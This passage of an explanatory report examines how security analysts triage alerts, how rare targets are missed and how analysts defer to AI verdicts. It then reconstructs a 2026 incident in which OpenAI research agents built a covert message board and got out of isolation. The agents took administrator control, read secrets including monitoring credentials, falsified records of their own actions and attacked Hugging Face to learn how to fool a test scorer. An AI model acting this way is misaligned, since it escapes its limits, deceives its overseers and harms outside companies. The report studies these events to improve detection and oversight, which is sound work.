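Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while another with a low opinion of their own ability gave several good ones. The three best performers compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the database of machines and looked for related events. Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database and they had not found it in time.

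The exercise may understate analysts' ability. Five minutes is short, colleagues normally discuss hard cases, and some participants may have understood a cause but described it badly. Two of the three reviewers had also helped choose the cases, and the participants were one small group in one SOC. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for earlier work on the same question and found only one close match, in which four practitioners judged ten alerts and got 36 of 40 verdicts right. They found no details of how often the explanations in that study were correct.

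### Why the reason matters for routing

An analyst can close an alert with only a verdict, but needs to know the cause to send it to the right people. In the invented case of the overnight tunnel, there was no attacker and the agent only fetched a file, so "harmless" is a defensible verdict for a security team. An exercise like Moosmann and colleagues' might mark it correct. But the analyst's reason was wrong, and as a result a safety team would not learn that the agent had broken a prohibition.

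A wrong explanation also does damage when an alert is escalated. Participants correctly identified true alarms 19 times but gave the correct explanation in only nine of those cases. Some just copied the name of the alert, such as "Suspected Botnet", as their explanation. Whoever receives such a ticket starts from the detection tool's guess about the cause. That guess will usually be a human attacker, because engineers wrote most detection rules with human attackers in mind.

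Even an explanation that is good by the study's standard may not be enough to route an alert. The reviewers accepted one that called the malicious script suspicious because it had come from the web browser Edge. That would help another analyst, but it does not establish whether a person, an intruder or an agent was using the browser. With agents, the complaint about missing information would often be justified, because the transcript may be in a system the analyst cannot open.

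### Shortcuts that could hide an agent

The studies document several ways that analysts and their tools handle an alert in seconds instead of minutes. These methods all make sense for ordinary alerts. None of the researchers examined alerts caused by AI agents, so the risks described below are inferences.

**Suppressing noisy rules.** Changing a rule once can prevent hundreds of future alerts. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that a SOC could remove every false positive this way, but would then miss some real incidents. Sophos found that coding agents often set off rules about stored credentials, so a busy SOC has good reason to exempt a popular agent from those rules. Those rules would then not alert the SOC if the agent took a password it was forbidden to use.

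**Merging similar alerts.** The tool that Yang and colleagues studied combined some alerts into summaries. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, the SOC got one alert that didn't list them. To recover the missing details, the researchers had to search connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years. The search raised the number of identifiable targets from about 18,000 to 69,000. An agent that tried ten ways round a block could likewise appear as one blocked connection, hiding the persistence that a safety team would most want to see.

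**Ignoring known machines.** A list of trusted machines saves analysts from investigating the same scanner every week, but it can be hard to keep accurate. The most persistent "attacker" in Yang and colleagues' data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. That missing entry only created noise. Exempting too much would be worse, because an agent running on a trusted server could inherit exemptions that were granted without agents in mind.

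**Recognising familiar patterns.** An analyst who has seen a hundred harmless connections from developers' machines can dismiss the next one at a glance and will nearly always be right. A misaligned coding agent works on the same machines with the same tools, often for the same developers, so a forbidden connection it makes could look just as familiar.

Analysts sometimes need facts about an organisation to settle an alert that logs cannot. One team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to another company until it found out that the customer had just bought that company. Another learned that a customer with a different working week from the team's was normally silent on Fridays. This knowledge describes what people and businesses do, but an agent may work at any hour and choose its own route to a goal. An analyst who knows that a company uses agents at night could therefore dismiss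 almost anything an agent does at night.

**Asking the owner.** When a server behaves oddly, asking the person responsible for it may be quicker than spending an hour searching the logs. A manager at an outsourced SOC described asking customers whether they had changed a server that had gone quiet. If an analyst asked about an agent, its owner might truthfully answer "yes, that's our agent", and the analyst might close the alert. But that answer would be just as true if the agent were hijacked or misaligned. The analyst would have to ask whether anyone had requested that particular action, and the owner might have to read the transcript to find out.

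**Treating a blocked action as finished.** One of the weaker explanations in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise was "action was prevented, it is OK". This is reasonable for the thousands of strangers who scan a network each week, since a SOC can do little more than block them. With an AI agent, analysts with the same habit would dismiss a failed attempt that a safety team would want to know about.

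### The newest survey, and a missing test

SANS Institute's 2026 survey asked respondents what prompts their SOC to respond. Endpoint alerts were the most common answer (86%), followed by automated SIEM alerts (78%), reports from users (77%), and the respondents' own searches for hidden threats (63%). The options also included news of high-profile attacks and warnings from human resources about dismissed employees. None of the options referred to AI agents or to the staff who run or study them, although a concern raised by someone using an agent could presumably count as a user report.

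Handovers between teams look weak even when no AI agent is involved. Only 24% of respondents described fully integrated dashboards and shared workflows between the SOC and the IT operations staff who run the network. A safety team, where one exists, usually works less closely with the SOC than IT operations does.

AI may also affect the explanations that analysts write. According to the survey, many SOCs use AI tools outside any defined workflow, and there is a risk that nobody will have the expertise to challenge the tools' confident, well-formatted output. Analysts who cannot find the cause of an alert themselves would probably struggle to notice when an AI-written explanation names the wrong one.

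The SANS survey is the most recent large one, but it is not fully independent. SANS sells training to security staff, and the security company Horizon3.ai sponsored the published report. Only about 150 of the 444 respondents answered the section on performance measures.

None of these studies or surveys tested how analysts handle alerts caused by AI agents. The two sets of interviews and the alert logs date from 2022 or earlier, before coding agents were common in companies, and all six of Moosmann and colleagues' cases had other causes. Sophos's data show which rules agents set off, but not what analysts concluded. Moosmann and colleagues' design would suit such a test well. Researchers could give analysts logs from obedient, hijacked and misaligned agents, show half of the analysts the agents' transcripts, and ask each analyst for a verdict, a cause and which team to notify.

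## What experiments show about people searching for rare signals

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. A SOC's analysts may therefore be worse at spotting real alerts because there are so few of them. Predicting the number of false alerts with Bayes' rule leaves out this effect, because the calculation assumes that the analyst's skill is fixed.

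### Targets that seldom appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with simulated airport baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. These are percentages of the targets that appeared, so they would not rise with fewer targets if people searched equally well.

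Researchers have since found the effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers. Training doesn't remove it; *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers.

People also seem to track how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who sees malware every week may therefore stay good at finding it but be poor at spotting a misaligned agent.

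People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they get into the habit of pressing the "no" button. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mostly to drifting attention, after testing 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. The button habit probably matters less in a SOC, where closing a ticket usually takes more than one key press. But an analyst can still stop searching early, by closing an alert after opening one log instead of three.

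These laboratory tasks differ from triage in important ways. Most participants are untrained and judge a picture in seconds, whereas an analyst may spend minutes on text from several systems and can ask a colleague. Laboratory targets are also far more common than misaligned agents. Anthropic's first review found one affected run in 23,500. At that rate, a volunteer who judged 1,000 runs a day would wait more than three weeks, on average, for the first target. The effect could be larger at such low rates, but testing that would be very expensive.

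### Malicious email

Judging email is closer to triage because it involves reading text. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock published an experiment in which people handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock considered it paradoxical that people become worse at catching the remaining attacks as a filter removes more of them.

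The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019). Each person in the 1% condition received only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for that condition is based on about 33 attacks.

In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and miss rates did not differ significantly between the groups. This isn't strong evidence against the effect, since even a long session at 1% contains few attacks. But the evidence that rarity makes people worse at judging email is much weaker than the evidence for images.

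### How false alarms affect analysts

Layman and Roden (2023) recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington for *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, through computing email lists, the IT security office and two security courses. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and chose whether to escalate or dismiss alarms about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. False alarms had causes such as mobile devices and virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be elsewhere.

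One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Layman and Roden use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which was 50% for the first group and 86% for the second.

| Median result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that the participant escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
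| All decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the fall in precision between Layman and Roden's two groups follows from Bayes' rule, without any change in judgement. Someone who escalates 83% of true alarms and 21% of false ones will have a precision of 80% when half of all alarms are false, and 39% when 86% are. The share of correct decisions was also almost the same in both groups. This weakens Layman and Roden's conclusion that reducing false alarms to 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate.

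The difference in speed is more informative, because both groups judged the same number of alarms. People who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer. Some may have been checking more carefully. One participant in that group reported escalating many doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

The experiment found no significant difference in the share of true alarms that people escalated. But people in the second group escalated a smaller share on average (69% against 78%) and had only seven true alarms each, so a real drop is still possible. Layman and Roden also note that Sawyer and Hancock saw a decline only when 99% of messages were harmless.

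The experiment in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) resembled SOC work in some ways. Its alarms were derived from real ones at the university, and participants got no feedback on their decisions, as is common in a SOC. But participants worked for less than an hour on a single type of alarm, with a playbook that had the information they needed to recognise false ones. An analyst who gets an alert about an agent may have no such playbook and no access to the transcript. Earlier research reviewed in *Cry Wolf* suggests that people who can't check an alarm tend towards accepting all alarms or ignoring all of them.

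### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

An hour-long experiment cannot show how months of alarms affect people. Hospitals have more experience of this, since their patient monitors frequently raise alarms that need no action. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications and defines alarm fatigue as sensory overload, emotional strain and a gradually weaker response after repeated exposure to alarms that need no action. The publications link it to slower responses, poor communication and burnout.

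The evidence on alarm fatigue is weaker than the term's familiarity might suggest. Studies most often measured it with questionnaires, and only two used laboratory tasks. Thirteen of the 23 original studies were cross-sectional, meaning they examined people at a single time, so it is hard to tell from them whether alarms exhaust nurses or exhausted nurses find alarms harder to bear. Findings on experience also conflict, with one study reporting more fatigue among staff with over ten years in the job and others reporting less. Michels and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, which is normal for a review meant to map a field.

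Too many true alarms can also cause fatigue, which is the most useful point for a SOC. Benign triggers, and not only false positives, may therefore tire analysts, although analysts interviewed in field studies disagreed about how much false alerts burdened them. Unlike a SOC alert, which can wait in a queue, a hospital alarm interrupts other work. A nurse can also often check the patient at once, while an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out.

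### When software gives its verdict first

Many SOCs now use AI to reduce this burden. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant's verdicts change analysts' decisions. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the assistant. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, which judged queues of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group worked without the assistant. The second saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts.

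The assistant had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added false verdicts. For example, Bono took a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, labelled it harmless and attached an explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one malicious email labelled "harmless" and one harmless email labelled "malicious".

| Assistant's verdict | Truth | Analysts' errors with the verdict | Analysts' errors without the assistant |
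|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the "malicious" verdicts, but they did defer to the "harmless" ones. Deferring helped when the assistant was right, but made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss an attack when it was wrong. The tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong is called automation bias.

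Deferring was reasonable, because the trial had told analysts that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were correct. Among the 20 emails with that verdict in each queue, seeing it prevented about four false alarms on average and added about 0.3 missed attacks. That is a good trade unless a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms. A missed phishing email may not do that much harm, but missing the first sign that a widely used model breaks its limits easily could.

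The order of the emails may also have contributed to the misses. Four of the first five emails were malicious, but only one of the other 20 was, so analysts may have become less alert. The group that saw the same order without verdicts could help separate the two causes, but the paper doesn't include that group when it compares these errors.

Bono instead concludes that software should close emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone, since analysts usually agree with those verdicts. The product already works this way, and Bono estimates that analysts using it would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But analysts in the trial caught about half of the emails that the assistant wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch these if they were closed automatically. A triage tool built to recognise intruders might well clear a misaligned agent's activity too, and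 then no analyst would see it.

Leaving the decision to a person does not fully solve the problem, because analysts in the trial also had the final say. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant in a working SOC that gathers evidence and drafts the report while the analyst decides. This spares the analyst the tedious work of searching several systems. But a draft can influence the analyst's decision just as a verdict can, especially if the assistant did not collect the agent's transcript.

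### Signs that match no known target

Participants in these experiments knew what they were looking for, whether it was a weapon, a phishing email or impossible travel. An analyst may never have been told to look for a misaligned agent, and the agent's traces may not match anything the analyst is looking for.

*How did I miss that?* comes closest to testing this. It was designed to mimic how radiologists overlook problems other than the one they are checking for. Observers looked for both specific targets (one particular object) and categorical targets (any member of a broad class). When categorical targets were rarer, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific ones. The difference disappeared when categorical targets were four times as common as specific ones.

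In a SOC, a known malicious address is a specific target, while "an agent exceeding its task" is a broad category. This category is also harder to judge than a category of objects, because the same command may be allowed in one task and forbidden in another. The observers in this experiment knew the categories, so analysts who have never heard of the category would probably do worse, though the experiment did not measure by how much.

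### Which remedies have worked

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help, nor did making them wait before answering. Filming them improved detection generally but did not reduce the effect. Studies of having two people search have had mixed results.

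The effect did disappear when researchers asked people which item most resembled a target, instead of whether a target was present. This wouldn't work at an airport, because every bag would produce a suspect item. It may suit a SOC better, since analysts could send a fixed number of the most suspicious agent runs to a safety team each day. But someone would still have to decide which runs were real problems, and the effect returned when researchers added a yes-or-no question as a second step.

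The best-supported remedy is to insert known test cases. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to an X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in an earlier project, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. But the bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

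Becker and colleagues spread the test cases through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Adding 50 test trials with feedback significantly improved detection in the real trials, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%. People looked more readily at items resembling the targets they had often seen in tests, but they did not look at more items overall.

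The remedy's main weakness is that test cases of one kind may not help people notice targets of another kind. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the test cases contained one letter, detection of the other did not improve. A SOC that tests its analysts only with simulated malware should therefore not expect them to get better at noticing misaligned agents. It would need test alerts based on agents, covering more than one way an agent can break a limit.

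The number of test cases may matter too. Becker and colleagues found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone. They added one test for every five real trials. At that ratio, the supercomputing centre whose staff were left with about 13,800 alerts a day would have to add about 2,760 test alerts daily. A smaller number might still help, particularly if the SOC added them only to alerts involving agents.

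Results from workplaces are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though a second reader is a high standard to beat. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 healthcare employees over eight months and found that the training offered limited value. Those employees were not analysts, and ten messages in eight months were unlikely to have made phishing seem common.

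## Four warnings before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach

Practice may help analysts notice rare events, but someone still has to act on them. Between late May and 19 July 2026, OpenAI staff had four signs that agents in its research systems were breaking their limits. Three came before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In one case, responders worked out much of what the agents were doing, then let them continue.

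The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute but includes very little about what staff were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it included no reasoning from OpenAI's employees.

### The test and the message board

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to test the limits of its models' abilities. The test environment was isolated and had no direct internet access, but agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package service. Many of them shared one login. On 12 May, during a training run unrelated to hacking, an agent couldn't reach a protein database file and left a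 note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which let agents communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

### Late May: a team sees the board

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed how the team classified what it saw, whether anyone opened a ticket, or whom the team told. The technical report covers the observation in one sentence and leaves it out of the table of key events.

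At 18:24 UTC that day, agents used Artifactory to reach an outside machine for the first time. Later that evening, more than six weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face, other agents got out by a separate route and wrote data to the company's site. They did this through other people's accounts, using access tokens that the users had left exposed in public. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the break-in, and it is unclear whether the team saw any of that day's activity.

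OpenAI does not describe any action taken in response to the team's observation. Agents kept using the board through June. On the evening of 26 June, some of them gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves.

One possible reason is that there is no set process for handling an observation like this. An alert goes to the SOC, where somebody has to close it or pass it on, but a researcher who notices an agent leaving odd notes can mention it to a colleague and go back to work. A security team would have wanted to know about the unapproved internet access, and a safety team would have wanted to know about the notes, but neither team would have heard unless the observers decided to write to them.

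### 27 June: responders find the cause and let the test run

The second sign was an ordinary security alert on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a port sweep in the research environment. Ports are the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, and a port sweep tries them on many machines to see which respond. Intruders often do this soon after getting in.

Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

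The responders had identified the service, the evaluation and the unexpected use, and the failure came afterwards. Their diagnosis was better than most in the triage exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, where fewer than a third of verdicts came with a correct explanation.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, but the most likely explanation is that the cause sounded harmless. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so a responder could reasonably see a port sweep from an ExploitGym run as expected behavior and call it a benign trigger. But OpenAI had intended each agent to work on its own task in isolation, so the purpose of the test could not explain why agents were exchanging messages or moving into the wider network.

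The June responders may also have seen only part of the problem. Agents had made themselves administrators the evening before. OpenAI writes that responders on 5 July found evidence of the agents' administrator access "this time", which implies that the June investigation had missed it. By 29 June the agents were running their own code on the Artifactory server, and they could still do so until the service failed on 4 July.

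OpenAI has not disclosed how the staff recorded the alert, so it is unclear whether this was a miss or a misroute. It was a miss if they closed the alert as harmless, although an unusual one because they had found the cause, and a misroute if they recorded a real but tolerable security event. Either way, the people who understood what the agents were doing had been asked to decide only whether a test should stop.

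The June alert is easy to overlook in OpenAI's publications. The technical report describes it in three sentences and omits it from the table of key events. OpenAI's blog post summarising the findings, published the same day, does not mention it. The press did report it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* put it near the top.

### 5 July: a security incident with a security fix

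Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED pointed out that the company had not explained the delay. While restoring the service, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, according to the technical report. They found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and added code that could run commands, which together showed that someone or something had taken administrator control.

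The responders treated this as a server compromise. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the weak points they had found. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. The same day, OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

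This was quick and orderly by the standards of ordinary incident response. The rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect, but it did not change the models. The model behind most of the later attack, an internal research prototype, was still inclined to make another board. OpenAI had trained it while agents had both the board and unapproved internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on.

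At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service went live, agents reached the internet again. By 16:01 they had a new message board in the same service.

One small hint came in between, on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI has not disclosed who or what made them, or whether anyone noticed. A security team could easily have taken the failures as proof that the repair worked, while a safety team might have suspected that something was still trying to get out.

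OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Its account of the July response doesn't mention any alignment or safety staff.

It is less clear whether the responders knew that agents had caused the damage. OpenAI first described the outage publicly in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted an internal investigation, which showed that agents had compromised the service. The responders also revoked the agents' credentials, which suggests that they knew. If they did, they still treated the problem as a server fault.

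### The attack, and what outside investigators could see

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't know this was happening. It later concluded that the transcript monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team in time, but it was not running such monitors on these tests.

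OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

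Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board and over 90% of them quickly joined in, according to the web version of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A responder who found the board on 8 July would have seen dozens of agents, but three days later there were hundreds, most of them attacking another company.

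The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but feared that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that OpenAI's models had never solved.

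The investigators had unusually good but limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

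OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. It could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that removed something important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they spent roughly $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls in drafting.

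OpenAI's own investigation process was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, which is the most important limit for the history of the four warnings. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their work can support the account of what the agents did in July, but not the account of who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, which still rests almost entirely on the company's word.

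### 16 to 20 July: two investigations of one incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

That was a sensible question, but OpenAI also had reason to ask whether its own agents were involved. According to OpenAI's later statement, the disclosure was about an AI agent that had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found its own package service under unauthorised control, and responders had traced earlier suspicious activity there to agents in a hacking test. This didn't prove a connection, since many organisations run agents and an outside attacker could have used one. But OpenAI could have searched its network records for traffic to Hugging Face during the attack. Its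 report doesn't mention such a search on 17 or 18 July.

The fourth sign came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based), when a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related activity involving internal accounts for Artifactory. Responders linked the alert to an ExploitGym run, but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The agents kept working during the five hours and 34 minutes before responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37.

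| Time on 19 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs Artifactory |
| Shortly after 16:35 | Agents gain access to a copy of a server's disk |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
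| 16:50 to 17:00 | An agent takes control of part of the live test environment, including connections that other agents are using |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test's challenges in the intended way |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them, but an intruder who had them might be able to interfere with the tool meant to detect intruders.

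OpenAI has not explained how the responders spent those five and a half hours. Some of the delay may have been technical. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that its responders had no reliable way to do so in July. They also needed time to establish what was happening, and many investigations take longer. But the agents reached the secrets only two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a response time that might be acceptable for a slow human intruder was too long here.

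The clean-up continued into the first hours of 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Some of the agents' access on 19 July came from material left over from the earlier attack. A different unreleased model, in a separate test, had found this material in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights.

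OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach when the two companies compared their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

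OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face breach by luck. The activity that triggered the 19 July alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and, by the company's account, played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

### What on-call staff knew and leaders did not

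On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board. The hardest part of this history to explain is why the leaders of the response to a break-in at Artifactory still did not know this eight days later, on 5 July.

In August, before OpenAI had published anything about the June alert, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". This is hard to reconcile with the technical report if "we" includes the on-call staff, but it makes sense if Stuckey meant the leaders. WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other executives. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but said that in hindsight OpenAI could have responded earlier and that it was still working on coordination.

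Several explanations fit the public information. The July incident began as an outage, so responders looking for related tickets may have searched for earlier outages and missed a port sweep. Or they may have known about the board and left it out when they briefed their leaders. OpenAI's wording allows for this because it covers only the leaders. A leader may also have heard of a "message board" and taken it for a harmless quirk of the test, although Stuckey's statement makes that less likely. The right remedy, such as better search, briefing or training, depends on which explanation is correct.

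All three alerts arrived on a weekend, and the one on 5 July fell during the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI has not suggested that staffing played a part. Still, a finding can easily be overlooked when weekend staff hand over to weekday staff, especially if the weekend staff have recorded that no action is needed.

Based on the usual form of such tickets, my best guess is that the cause was simpler and the June responders recorded the board as a detail of a test rather than as a discovery about a model.

 

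If so, nobody had a reason to pass it on. The internal team may also have had no reason to pass on what it observed in late May. Two groups of staff had seen the board by the end of June, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that either group knew about the other.

Better communication might not have been enough. If the July leaders had known about the board, they would have had reason to ask what the models had learned from using it for nearly eight weeks, and to keep the tests off until someone found out. But the June responders knew about the board and still advised that the run could continue. The information had to reach someone who understood what it meant for the model, not necessarily someone more senior.

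### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI wrote in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report of the same day says only that they "could have". OpenAI also acknowledged in the blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident.

Both sentences appeal to hindsight, as did Stuckey, who wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day" was very different from what the company knew later. The argument has some merit, because people who know how a story ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. The four signs stand out partly because we now see them without the other activity that surrounded them. OpenAI's researchers were running tens of thousands of agents at once, and an agent that writes a file to a package service is not obviously dangerous.

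OpenAI staff saw the board in May and again in June, but the company had not yet disclosed this when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the case on 8 August. Willison (2026) could see how a company running thousands of training tasks in parallel might miss a tiny subset of agents leaving each other messages in filenames. The scale of the work is a good explanation for not seeing the board, but it is a much weaker excuse for not acting after staff had found it.

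It is fairer to judge each group by what it could have done with what it knew at the time. The June responders knew that agents were communicating through an unapproved channel and using it to move through the network, although they did not know that agents would attack Hugging Face. Pausing one internal test would have lost some computing time and perhaps delayed a result, but it would not have affected any customer. Even if the responders had good reason to let the test run, telling a safety team would have taken almost no effort.

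The criticism of the July response relies even less on hindsight. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, a security specialist on the firm's faculty, who called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring after learning that its agents were exploiting Artifactory. That is a strong word for a team that rebuilt a compromised service overnight, but close monitoring after an intrusion is standard practice. The measures OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July are all restrictions and repairs, with no added monitoring.

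There may also have been a more general warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes the opening of a New York Times investigation from September. According to the Times, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no additional security measures followed. The Times based its report on messages it viewed and on unnamed workers. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they would not have alerted anyone to the board. But if the account is right, employees had already noticed some of the gaps that looked obvious after the incident.

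The public record may still change. OpenAI's statement of 21 July mentioned none of the first three signs. The Black Hat talk added the July outage, and the May and June signs became public only on 26 August. In October, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired safety team members involved in the investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

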